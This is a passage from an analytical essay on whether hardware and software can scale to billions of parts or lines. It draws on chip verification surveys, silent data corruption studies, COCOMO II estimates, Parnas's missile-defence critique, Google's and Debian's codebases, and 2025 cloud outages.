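Evidence that these methods are falling behind comes from Siemens, which sells chip-checking software. Since 2007 it has surveyed engineers with the Wilson Research Group about what it calls first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip was good enough for production and needed no respin. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that the success rate fell to 5 percent this year:

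| Survey | Projects whose first silicon worked | How participants were recruited |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33% (26% in 2018) | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | Outside sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Outside sample provider |

The decline came despite much more checking. SemiWiki reports that the number of engineers who specialise in checking grew by 144 percent between 2014 and 2022, while the number of designers grew by 50 percent. By 2022 a typical project had as many checkers as designers, and the designers spent about half their time on checking, so checking took about three-quarters of the engineers' time overall. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Harry Foster, who runs the survey, as saying that 75 percent of projects were late in 2024, compared with about two-thirds historically.

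For nearly two decades after Ray's essay, chip designs grew and the success rate stayed almost the same, so checking must have improved about as fast as complexity grew. Foster's team thinks this has now changed. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, on Siemens' training site Verification Academy, argues that failures increasingly arise where separately checked parts meet. Each circuit may be correct, and the software may start normally in emulation, yet the finished chip fails under some combination of workload, power use and software that no team was responsible for. Mars Polar Lander failed in much the same way. If this explanation is right, it is the best evidence from the history of processors for Ray's claim that complexity is growing faster than conventional design can handle.

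However, only 320 of the 604 participants in Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* worked on this type of chip, so 5 percent is about 16 people. The fall from 14 percent is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but a change in who took part might explain it. Many of the participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.

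Siemens also changed how it finds participants. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing the surveys up to 2022 directly with those since 2024. The report on the 2024 survey, however, says that it still used industry lists. The new method can't explain the whole decline, because the rate had already fallen to 24 percent under the old method and fell again between two surveys that used the new one.

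Siemens has not shown that complexity is the cause either. Its latest study warns against any single explanation, and its older results are mixed. In the 2014 survey, fewer small designs than large ones worked the first time. Foster (2015) suggested that this was partly because projects with small designs had fewer checkers and used less advanced methods. In 2022 nearly half the designs with fewer than a million gates (the simple circuits that make up a chip's logic) needed a respin because of analogue faults, according to Siemens' *Part 12*. Analogue circuits handle continuously varying voltages, and tuning them is a different problem from managing a vast number of parts.

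Inexperience probably matters too. According to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, the decline is especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. The students who built CubeSats had similar trouble with much simpler machines.

A respin also isn't the kind of failure Ray and Kurzweil were arguing about. Engineers usually find the fault in their own laboratory, correct it, and sell a chip that works. The survey is good evidence that complex chips are taking longer and becoming more expensive to get right, but it does not measure how often they fail in use.

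### Wrong answers without an alarm

Even a well-designed processor may calculate wrongly because it was badly made or has deteriorated. In silent data corruption, the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result, with no crash or error message to alert the computer's owner. Engineers had known for decades that this could happen, but companies with very large numbers of computers published the first detailed accounts in 2021.

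*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues at Meta, 2021) described a processor core that miscalculated 1.1⁵³, returning 0 for the whole-number part instead of 156. A program used this result as the size of a file, treated the file as empty, and lost the data. Google's *Cores that don't count*, from the same year, described a change to widely used software that was correct but made servers use some previously rare instructions more often. Some cores could not carry out those instructions properly, which nobody had noticed until then.

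Google has since published measurements from its data centres. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million processors have manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed, whereas the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 in every million can silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven types of computer, with no clear trend over four generations. Any trend might be hard to see, because newer types have been in use for less time and tests have improved.

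When the Google team ran tests on defective processors of two types, the median processor gave a wrong result about once every 51 days. A company with a million processors would have about 1,000 defective ones, and if ordinary programs trigger errors about as often as the tests did, it would get roughly 20 silent errors a day.

These are random faults, so they do not show that processors have become too complex to design. But the complexity of the circuits makes the defects harder to find. Mitra and colleagues say that a thorough test can take hours, while manufacturers consider more than a few minutes per chip impractical. When Google sent selected defective chips back, the manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36 percent of them.

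Voting would catch most of these errors, but it requires running every calculation three times, which takes far too much computing power for ordinary use. Error-correcting codes protect memory by storing a few extra digits with each number, but they can't detect an addition error that a processor made before storing the result.

Companies therefore test processors repeatedly after installing them. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* describes two of Meta's tools. One tests a computer whenever it is out of service for another reason, and the other runs tests lasting milliseconds alongside normal work. For one type of computer at Google, tests before use found 12 percent of the defective machines, and later tests found another 29 percent. Engineers found 49 percent by investigating crashes and other suspicious events, and checks built into important programs caught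 the remaining 10 percent.

Some calculations come with a cheap check. Suppose a program multiplies two tables of numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. The program can also get these totals by adding up the rows of the second table (11 and 15) and multiplying the first table by those sums. This gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the processor had returned 23 instead of 22, the first total would not have matched. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, and the check adds only about a million more.

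Rounding complicates this, because the two totals may differ slightly even on a sound processor. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with this by repeating any suspicious calculation and comparing the results exactly. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, the system ran on graphics processors training language models. It slowed the work by 0.86 percent and found 18 incidents in 35 million processor-hours. At that rate, a group of 10,000 processors would have an incident about every eight days.

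In *SDCs in the Wild*, another ByteDance team, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), studied 23 of the company's defective processors. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before use, while 40 percent appeared after about a year. The team attributes the late faults to gradual wear, whereas Mitra and colleagues usually saw chips fail too early for ageing to be the cause. The two ByteDance papers also disagree about how well standard tests work. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent of defective processors, but Lei and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic program catches about 70 percent. Both figures may be too favourable to the tests, because they leave out defective processors that no method has caught.

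## How effort, faults and project failure grow with program size

A program can run the same piece of code many times, so software does not grow by repetition as chips do. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gives this lack of repetition as one reason software is less reliable than hardware. Most lines in a billion-line program would therefore differ, and people designing it conventionally would have to write and check them all.

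### Why a line should cost more in a larger program

Larger programs need more programmers, who have to keep one another informed. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, just as there are among *n* parts of a machine. Ten programmers form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, about 11,000 times as many. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, made this argument famous.

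Managers can avoid most of that growth. If they split the thousand programmers into 100 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to people outside their team, there are 4,500 pairs within teams and 4,950 pairs of leaders, less than 2 percent of the original number. Speakers at a workshop on very large systems recommended splitting thousand-person teams this way, according to National Academies Press' *Summary of Workshop Discussions*. But they considered it risky unless everyone had first agreed on the main interfaces, where one team's code exchanges data with another's. The mix-up over units that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter happened at such an interface.

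### What a billion lines would cost

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this is COCOMO II, a formula that researchers at the University of Southern California fitted to 161 software projects. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives it, for a project that is average in difficulty, staff and tools, as:

effort in person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)ᴱ

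A person-month is 152 hours of work. If the exponent E is 1, doubling the size of a program doubles the effort. If E is above 1, the effort more than doubles. The USC researchers attribute this mainly to communication between people and to fitting the parts together. E depends on five ratings of the project, such as how familiar the task is and how well the people involved cooperate. It is 0.91 with the best ratings, 1.0997 with nominal ones and 1.226 with the worst.

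For a million lines at nominal ratings, the formula gives about 5,900 person-months (2.94 × 1,000^1.0997). For a billion lines, it gives about 11.7 million person-months, or 970,000 person-years, which is about twice the work of writing a thousand separate million-line programs.

| Exponent E | Effort for a million lines (person-months) | Effort for a billion lines (person-months) | A billion lines compared with a thousand separate million-line programs |
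|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (best ratings) | 1,600 | 0.85 million | 0.54 times the effort |
| 1.0997 (nominal) | 5,900 | 11.7 million | 2.0 times |
| 1.226 (worst ratings) | 14,000 | 66.7 million | 4.8 times |

COCOMO II also estimates calendar time. At nominal ratings, a million lines would take about five years with an average of 100 people, and a billion lines would take about 54 years with an average of 18,000. Miller, Shull and Zubrow (2018), in *Exploring the Department of Defense Software Factbook*, assume that a person-year costs $150,000, so the billion-line program would cost about $146 billion, or $2.7 billion a year. A rich government could pay that. The 54 years are a bigger obstacle, because users' needs would change long before the program was finished.

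All these figures come from applying the formula to programs far larger than the projects it was meant for. The USC researchers call a product of a million lines "very large", and a billion lines is a thousand times that. Miller and colleagues analysed 287 American defence software projects, each a single release or component rather than a whole weapon system, and found a typical size of about 40,000 lines. A billion lines is 25,000 times that. The formula gives a finite effort for any size, but the 161 ordinary projects behind it could not have revealed a limit far above their own sizes.

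The formula also assumes that programmers write every line from scratch. Miller and colleagues follow COCOMO II in counting each reused line as a fraction of a new one. For unchanged code, that fraction is 0.3 times the share of integration and testing that must be redone. If 900 million of the billion lines are old and unchanged and need a tenth of the usual integration and testing, they count as 27 million new lines. Adding the 100 million lines that are new gives a total of 127 million, and the estimate falls to about 100,000 person-years, roughly a tenth of what it was. Large-scale reuse is fairly common. Speakers at the National Academies workshop reported that 32 percent of the components in 25 NASA ground systems came from earlier systems, sometimes with changes, and that the proportion for spacecraft was as high as 80 percent.

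### Is there really a penalty for size?

The twofold penalty depends entirely on an exponent that researchers have not determined precisely. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of twelve studies whose exponents ranged from 0.66 to 1.49. Compared with 1,000 programs of a million lines each, a billion-line program would take about a tenth of the effort at the lowest exponent and about 30 times the effort at the highest. Eight of the twelve exponents were below 1, which would mean that larger projects are more productive, although most software professionals seem to believe the opposite.

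Much of this disagreement may come from the statistics. To estimate the exponent, researchers usually plot the logarithm of each project's effort against the logarithm of its size and fit a straight line. The standard method treats the sizes as exact and attributes all the scatter to the effort. Researchers can equally well treat the effort as exact and predict the size from it. The two methods give the same line only if the points have no scatter. Jørgensen and Kitchenham show that the product of the two slopes equals the square of the correlation between the two logarithms.

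Suppose that log effort and log size vary equally across projects and have a correlation of 0.8. Predicting effort from size then gives an exponent of 0.8, so larger projects look more productive. Predicting size from effort also gives a slope of 0.8, but this means that effort grows as size to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25, so larger projects look less productive. From the same data, we would estimate that the billion-line program takes either a quarter of the effort of a thousand smaller programs or 5.6 times as much, depending on which variable we predicted.

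Neither variable is exact. If the same people wrote the same program twice, they would probably spend a different number of hours and produce a different amount of code. The Shape of Code's *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) allows for error in the sizes and fits a line midway between the two extremes, but describes its assumed error of 10 percent as a guess. Comstock, Jiang and Davies, in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, also report no consensus on whether larger projects gain or lose productivity. A modest productivity penalty for larger projects still seems plausible, because communication and integration take time. But nobody has measured it reliably even for ordinary projects, let alone for a billion lines.

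Planners also do not know a program's size in advance. Hira (2020), in *Calibrating COCOMO® II for functional size metrics*, writes that lines of code are hard to estimate until a project is nearly complete. She adapted COCOMO II to use function points instead, which measure a program by the inputs, outputs and stored data that its users can see. Her version's estimates came within 25 percent of the actual effort 68 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the best alternative she tested.

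### Faults in a billion lines

A billion-line program would have 500,000 known faults at the drip pump's density of 0.5 per thousand lines. It would have between one and two million potential defects at the density implied by the leaked memo about Windows 2000. Most of these might never matter. If 2 percent of the faults caused most of the failures, as Adams found at IBM, that 2 percent would be 10,000 of the 500,000.

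These calculations assume that fault density stays the same as a program grows. In Linux, it roughly doubled between 1994 and 2001, then fell by more than half between 2003 and 2011. If a program with a million lines and 500 faults grew to a billion lines, it would have about 2.5 million faults if its fault density changed with size as Linux's did in the first period, or about 1,200 if it changed as in the second.

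Neither forecast is credible, because size was only one influence on how fast developers introduced and corrected faults. But the second period shows that a program can grow without its fault density rising.

Comparisons of large and small modules (the separate pieces of a program) within one system are easy to misread. Suppose testers examine each module until they find one fault and then move on to the next. A 100-line module will have a known density of ten faults per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line module will have a density of one. The larger module will look ten times better only because its single fault is divided by more lines. The result also would not carry over to whole programs, since a billion-line program can consist of small modules or large ones.

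The number of connections between components may matter more than the number of lines of code. Speakers at the National Academies workshop said that components that interact more with others tend to have more faults and take more effort to correct. This is only a correlation, and the most connected components may have more faults because they perform the hardest tasks. But the losses of Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander fit this pattern better than a rule based on size alone.

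### Cancelled and late projects

Gibbs (1994), in *Software's Chronic Crisis*, reports that for every six large software systems that went into operation, developers cancelled two others. The average project took 50% longer than planned, and larger projects generally did worse. About three-quarters of all large systems were "operating failures", which either did not work as intended or were not used.

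Gibbs's figures, from an article written eight years before Ray's essay, cover very different things, though they sound as alarming as anything Ray claimed. A cancelled project never delivered any service, so it has not failed in the sense used for satellites and operating systems. The "operating failures" category combines software that does not work with software that nobody wanted. Gibbs also does not define "large" or give figures for small systems for comparison.

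Gibbs also cites a survey by IBM's consulting group with a more clearly defined sample of 24 leading companies that had developed large systems running on many connected computers. Of their projects, 55 percent cost more than expected, 68 percent took longer and 88 percent needed substantial redesign. The survey did not report how reliably the finished programs ran, and it too had no small projects for comparison.

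An example from Gibbs shows how hard it is to separate size from other causes. In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration began replacing its air-traffic control system with a program of more than a million lines, spread across hundreds of computers. The agency expected to pay IBM about $500 a line, five times the industry average for well-managed projects, and ended up paying $700 to $900. By 1994 the central part of the system was about five years late and more than $1 billion over budget, and the agency had decided to cancel two of the other three main parts.

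At COCOMO II's nominal exponent, a line in a million-line program costs only twice as much as a line in a thousand-line program. Size alone therefore can't explain the air-traffic control program's price, which was seven to nine times the average. Air-traffic control is demanding, so the program would have been expensive anyway. But Gibbs also cites a report that IBM's managers routinely ignored their own cost estimates, and an internal agency report that programmers had to rewrite every line once on average. The agency also kept changing its requirements. The National Academies workshop heard that some 40 reviews of American defence programmes had found seven recurring problems, with badly defined requirements listed first.

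Suppose that a quarter of large projects get cancelled, as Gibbs's figures imply, and that a billion-line program consists of a thousand such projects. If each project had only one chance, the probability that all of them would succeed would, by the series rule, be 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But people can restart cancelled projects. If every attempt has the same chance of success, they will need about 1,333 attempts on average to finish all thousand. The cancellations then cause delays and raise the cost by at most about a third, but they don't make the program impossible.

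Trends in cost, fault density and project failure therefore show no size beyond which people cannot build software. They do suggest that very large programs are expensive, late and full of faults, and that anyone who tried to write a billion lines as a single project would probably give up. This conclusion is weaker than Ray's claim, but it is a good reason to build such software gradually from parts that already work.

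### Parnas's case against missile-defence software

David Parnas's argument comes closer to showing that people cannot build a certain kind of software. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel that advised the Pentagon on the computing it would need. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software. He did not object to weapons research and took no position on the politics.

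The software would have to track missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. Parnas argued that people need to know how the targets behave to write such a program, and the enemy could change that behavior on the day of the attack. The enemy would also try to destroy parts of the system. Engineers can design software to keep working when some of its equipment fails, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when the failures were predictable from experience, rare and independent of one another, and the system had spare capacity and deadlines it could safely miss. None of these conditions would hold during an attack.

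His main objection was that nobody could test the system realistically without a nuclear war. He wrote that no one had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions, and that even tested military software showed bugs in battle. Programmers normally correct such bugs on the spot. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they wrote debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. Programmers would have no time to correct bugs during a missile attack.

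Parnas lists size last among six difficulties. He expected the program to be much larger than any before it, and he agreed that software gets harder to build with more lines of code, separately modified parts and interfaces. But he wrote that other characteristics would make this system harder than its predecessors "independent of size".

Parnas did not expect better methods to solve the problem either. In 1977 he began rewriting a Navy program to show that the methods academics recommended would work in practice. The project was meant to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. Parnas concluded that the methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they depend on experience with similar systems, which nobody had for missile defence. Lack of experience has a much milder effect in COCOMO II. Rating a project as thoroughly unprecedented instead of thoroughly familiar raises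 the exponent by 0.062, which multiplies the estimated effort for a million-line program by about 1.5.

Parnas was also suspicious of an alternative to ordinary programming then popular in artificial intelligence, in which researchers collected rules of thumb from human experts and added a rule whenever the program met a case it could not handle. He found the resulting programs poorly understood and hard to predict, and wrote that "one never knows when the program will fail". Ray later hoped that evolution, which also works by trial and error, would take software past the limits of conventional design. But Parnas was criticising hand-written rules, so his objection does not automatically apply to evolved or trained programs.

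The resignation started a public argument among computer scientists. *Science* reported on it within a month, according to *Statement on SDI* (1985), a text in the files of the artificial-intelligence researcher John McCarthy. *Computing for SDI* (1985), also in his files, replies that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Defenders of the project could also point to spaceflight, where hardware had caused far more failures than programming errors had.

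The reply about verification is correct, but it does not address Parnas's claim that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". A program might work perfectly in its first battle even if nobody had good grounds to expect it to. People could verify the program only against a specification, and Parnas argued that nobody knew enough about the attack to write a reliable one. The comparison with spaceflight is even weaker, because space engineers can rehearse most of a mission on the ground and often correct the software during the flight.

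Butler and Finelli's later calculations support Parnas, since they show that even years of realistic testing cannot establish a very low failure rate. But missile defence might not need such a low rate. A system that stopped most of the missiles could save millions of lives, even if it fell well short of Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. Parnas judged the software by that goal, and his argument is less decisive against a more modest one. The United States never built the system Reagan described, so nobody found out how well its software would have worked.

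Parnas explained that much other software is reliable enough to use because programmers don't expect it to be right the first time, and spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they do writing it. This explanation covers both Kurzweil's landing software and Ray's operating systems, and it sets no limit on the number of lines. Most of Parnas's objections would apply to a 10,000-line program that had to work the first time against an enemy trying to defeat it, but few would apply to a billion-line program that people used and corrected every day.

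## Codebases that already hold a billion lines

By January 2015, Google kept about two billion lines of code in one shared repository. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports that the repository holds most of the company's code and the history of every change. More than 25,000 developers used it. On a typical workday they made 16,000 changes, and automated programs made another 24,000.

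The two billion lines are in nine million source files. The repository held about a billion files in total, but that includes copies made for releases, deleted files, settings and documents. Potvin and Levenberg do not say whether they counted blank lines and comments. The repository includes open-source code that outsiders wrote, but not the code of Google's Android and Chrome teams, which is kept elsewhere. Excluding automated changes and imported code, developers changed about 15 million lines a week in 2014, roughly the size of the whole Linux kernel at the time.

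For a single program of two billion lines, COCOMO II's nominal formula gives about 2.1 million person-years. Google was about 18 years old, so even 25,000 developers working from its first day would have put in only 450,000 person-years. The formula assumes that larger programs take more effort per line, but treating the code as 2,000 separate programs still gives an estimate of about 980,000 person-years. Copied, imported and generated code probably explains some of the gap, and the formula may not apply to a company like Google.

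### Debian's billion lines

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separately written programs, called packages. Debian (2025) announced its thirteenth version with a count of 1,463,291,186 lines. Debian's *Statistics*, which the project keeps up to date, gives a slightly higher figure for the same version and shows how the collection grew:

| Version | Year of release | Lines of code | Source packages | Average lines per package |
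|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2002 | 143 million | 5,580 | 25,700 |
| 6 | 2011 | 454 million | 14,948 | 30,400 |
| 10 | 2019 | 1,175 million | 28,939 | 40,600 |
| 13 | 2025 | 1,487 million | 38,067 | 39,100 |

The total grew more than tenfold between 2002 and 2025, mainly because Debian added packages. The number of packages rose almost sevenfold, while the average package grew by only about 50%.

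According to *Debian* (2014), a blog post about the project's statistics, a program called sloccount counts the lines in every source package, excluding blank lines and comments. But *Measuring Woody* used the same program on version 3.0 and found about 105 million lines, not 143 million. The two counts must have included different files.

A stricter count would also exclude XML, a format used mostly for data and documents, which would reduce version 13 to about 1.38 billion lines. Excluding copies could reduce the count much more. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) cites an analysis of more than four million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which exact copies of files made up almost 70 percent of the code. If Debian had the same share of copies, about 450 million of its lines would be original. Its share is probably lower, because Debian discourages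 packages from carrying their own copies of shared code.

The number of official Debian developers has hardly changed, from 831 in 2003 to 996 in 2023 (anarcat, 2023, *How big is Debian?*). anarcat, one of these developers, also wrote that Debian had fixed ten times fewer bugs per line than twenty years earlier. But the post's own figures give about one fixed bug per thousand lines both times, with 100,000 for 100 million lines in the earlier count and about a million for a billion lines in the later one. This rate isn't a fault density, because it leaves out known bugs that nobody has fixed.

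### One piece of software or many?

Whether these counts refute Ray depends on what counts as one piece of software. There are at least four possibilities:

| Kind of software | Example | Has it reached a billion lines? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared codebase, in which people store and manage many programs together | Google's repository | Yes, by 2015 |
| A distribution of mostly independent programs, tested so that people can install them together | Debian | Yes, by 2019 |
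| A running service, made of many programs that call one another | Amazon's cloud services | Probably, but operators rarely publish counts |
| One tightly coupled program, in which a fault in any part can stop the rest | The Linux kernel, with about 40 million lines | No known example |

Ray doubted that people could "produce and manage" software with hundreds of millions of lines, let alone billions. Google's repository is a clear counterexample if a shared codebase qualifies, because one company organised the work and its developers can change nearly any part of the code.

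Debian is a weaker counterexample because its volunteers did not write most of the software. *Underproduction* (2021) explains that people who work on a distribution mainly package other people's programs and manage their installation and updates. But Ray's own examples included operating systems, which already came with many separate programs. If such collections count as one system, the lower end of his forecast was already wrong, because Debian passed 100 million lines in 2002, the year his essay appeared in print.

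Ray may still be right about a billion lines if he meant one tightly coupled program. Lanier's forecast was about individual programs, so Google's repository and Debian, which are collections of programs, do not refute it. The Linux kernel does refute it, unless one counts only the code that a single computer loads.

Most people who want a billion lines of software have no reason to make them a single program, though. Potvin and Levenberg stress that a single codebase "in no way implies monolithic software design". Debian's packages are not completely independent, however. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) treats them as a network and compares it with the networks through which genes regulate one another. A fault in a widely used library can affect thousands of packages, many more than a fault in a chess program would.

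### How a change gets into Google's code

Suppose a Google developer wants to replace a function that calculates dates, and programs all over the company call it. Based on Potvin and Levenberg's description, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The developer edits the code in a private workspace, which shows the whole repository but stores only the files the developer changes. An average workspace contains fewer than ten.
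2. Automated checks look for known mistakes and run tests.
3. Another developer reviews the quality of the change. Every directory also has owners, and one of them must agree that the change belongs there.
4. The developer adds the new function but leaves the old one in place. A tool called Rosie then divides the remaining work by directory, tests each part separately, and sends it to the right reviewers. The developer deletes the old function once nothing calls it.
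5. After each change enters the main copy of the code, Google's build system works out which other code depends on it, then rebuilds and tests that code. If the change breaks many programs, another system removes it automatically.
6. A team that wants to release its program takes a snapshot of the main copy. It can put risky new features behind a flag, a setting that switches between the old code and the new.
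7. The team releases the new version in stages and watches for errors. If there are too many, it switches the flag back or reinstalls the previous version.

For such a change, the developer has to understand the date function, the owners have to understand their own directories, and the build system tracks the dependencies, so nobody has to understand all two billion lines. Ray worried that people would have to think of ever more cases as software grew. At Google each person still thinks about a fairly small part, although they can all miss faults in the connections between parts.

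Keeping one current version of everything also prevents version conflicts, a common problem. Suppose a program uses a map library and a calendar library, and both use the date library. If the map library needs an old version of the date library and the calendar library needs a new one, the program may be impossible to build. At Google, whoever changes the date library is expected to update everything that uses it at the same time.

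This arrangement takes a lot of work to maintain. Google could not find a version-control system (software that stores code and its history) able to handle the load, so it built one. Easy sharing also encouraged teams to depend on code they did not need, so since 2011 teams have had to explicitly mark new interfaces as available before other teams can use them. Rosie made sweeping changes so easy that reviewers had too many to read, and in 2013 Google set up a committee to decide which were worth making.

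### Error budgets

With 40,000 changes a day, some faults will get through. If checking missed a serious fault in one change out of 10,000, four serious faults would get through each day. Many operators therefore decide in advance how much failure they will accept, and call this allowance an *error budget*.

A service that promises to be available 99.99 percent of the time can be down for about 52 and a half minutes a year. At 99.9 percent, it can be down for almost nine hours, and at 99.999 percent, for about five minutes. The team can keep releasing new features until the service has used up its allowed downtime. The team then stops risky releases and works on reliability.

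The budget also shows the value of releasing to a small share of users first. If a bad release makes a service fail for 20 minutes before engineers withdraw it, three such releases to all users in a year will exceed a 99.99 percent budget. If each goes to only 1 percent of users, it is equivalent to 0.2 minutes of total outage, and about 260 fit within the year's budget.

Failures in dependencies also use up the budget. If a service needs ten others, each available 99.99 percent of the time, and their failures never overlap, it will be down for nearly nine hours a year even if its own code is perfect. Its engineers can reduce this downtime by making it work without some of them, for instance by showing yesterday's exchange rates when today's are unavailable.

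### What the US Army's study expected

In the mid-2000s the US Army asked the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, how to build future systems "likely to have billions of lines of code". *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems* (Feiler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2006) answered that current practices "simply will not scale" and that the problem required breakthrough research.

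Feiler and colleagues compared an ordinary large system to a building, and the systems the Army wanted to a city. No one designs a whole city the way an architect designs a building. Many people build parts of it for their own purposes, under shared rules, and the city has to keep working while they do. They expected the same of very large software. Its users would want incompatible things, its parts would come from different places and never quite match, and no central authority could settle every conflict.

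They also expected software and hardware failures to be "the norm rather than the exception", because even rare failures happen often when a system has enough parts and users. A city has a fire brigade for the same reason, even though most buildings never burn down.

Potvin and Levenberg say that Google's repository meets the study's definition of an ultra-large-scale system, so it can be used to test these expectations. The expectation about failures was right. The repository handled an average of about 500,000 requests a second on workdays, so if one in a million failed, there would be a failure every two seconds.

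The expectation that control would be decentralised was only partly right. Google's directories have separate owners, but the repository is highly centralised. Everyone works on the same version, changes enter it one at a time, and specialist teams update code throughout the company. Feiler and colleagues had written that putting all changes in sequence would cause unacceptable delays, but Google's developers prepare changes simultaneously and computers then put them in sequence, on average about one every two seconds. Debian is more like a city, since thousands of independent groups write its programs, but it still has common rules and releases each version as a whole.

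Feiler and colleagues were too pessimistic about existing methods. Code review, automated tests and version control all existed in 2006. Google needed new tools to use them at that scale, but most of its approach extends ordinary practice, which Feiler and colleagues had said would not be enough. Their own evidence was mixed. They cited a survey by the Standish Group, a consulting firm, which judged 34 percent of software projects successful, up from 16 percent in 1994. They called this "still far from adequate", but the increase doesn't suggest that methods were falling further behind.

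However, Google's success doesn't show that the Army could have built what it wanted. The study was about military networks in which many contractors would write the software, communications would be scarce and an enemy would attack the system. Potvin and Levenberg think their approach suits open, collaborative organisations and would work badly where groups hide much of their code from one another. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme, one of the study's examples, was cancelled in 2009, although its software was only one of several problems. Even so, *Executive Summary of the ULS Report*, a revised version of the study for civilian readers, says that software in any field will face the same issues of scale and complexity.

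Feiler and colleagues thought the Web gave a preview of such systems, but noted that its parts were only loosely connected, so most failures had little effect on most users. This has become less true as businesses have moved their websites and data to a few large cloud companies.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, databases and other services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a 14.5-hour outage at the company's data centres in Northern Virginia. The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

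Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS keeps the addresses current with a program called the Planner, which writes new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, which put the lists into use. The copies run in separate places so that updates can continue if one fails.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow one replaced this with its old list. The faster Enactor, which was deleting outdated lists, then deleted the list the slow one had just installed. This left DynamoDB's main address blank, and the automatic system could not repair it.

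This race could not have happened with a single Enactor. The copies protected AWS against random faults, but they also created a new way for a design fault to cause a failure. The simple formula for spare parts does not include this effect.

AWS engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours. But the failure had already spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2's management programs use DynamoDB to check that each physical server is available. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed checking at once that the checks expired before they could finish, and the programs kept retrying. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers had to limit new requests and restart the programs, and by then a large backlog of network settings had built up.

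New virtual computers therefore started without working network connections. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among computers, sometimes misclassified healthy machines as broken and took them out of service. Engineers had to switch off part of this automatic protection to restore capacity. Virtual computers already running kept running, so many customers lost only some of their services.

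The DynamoDB failure itself lasted just under three hours, so about four-fifths of the outage came after that failure ended. A three-hour total outage would use up more than three years of a 99.99 percent error budget. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region also could not use one type of login for Redshift, another AWS database, because a fault made that login depend on a service in Virginia.

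After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition between them. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and to test the recovery of EC2's management programs. These are ordinary engineering measures, but they address only the sequence of events that caused this outage.

### Google Cloud and Cloudflare

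Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 was more like the CrowdStrike failure. According to Google's incident report, engineers had recently added code to a program that checks whether customers' requests are allowed. They released it region by region, but no test or customer triggered the faulty part. Then someone entered a new policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds. The program could not handle the blanks and crashed everywhere. Engineers identified the cause within about ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within forty. In the largest region, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery took about two hours and forty minutes.

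Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. The company reported that a change to database permissions had made a query return duplicate rows. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors and sends across its network every few minutes. The file then exceeded a fixed size limit in the program that read it, and the program failed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working after nearly six. On 5 December another change went to the whole network at once and exposed an old bug, which disrupted about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

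In the Google and Cloudflare outages, a small change in data or settings triggered a previously harmless fault. Google had released its code gradually, but the policy that triggered the fault reached every region almost immediately. CrowdStrike had made the same mistake a year earlier.

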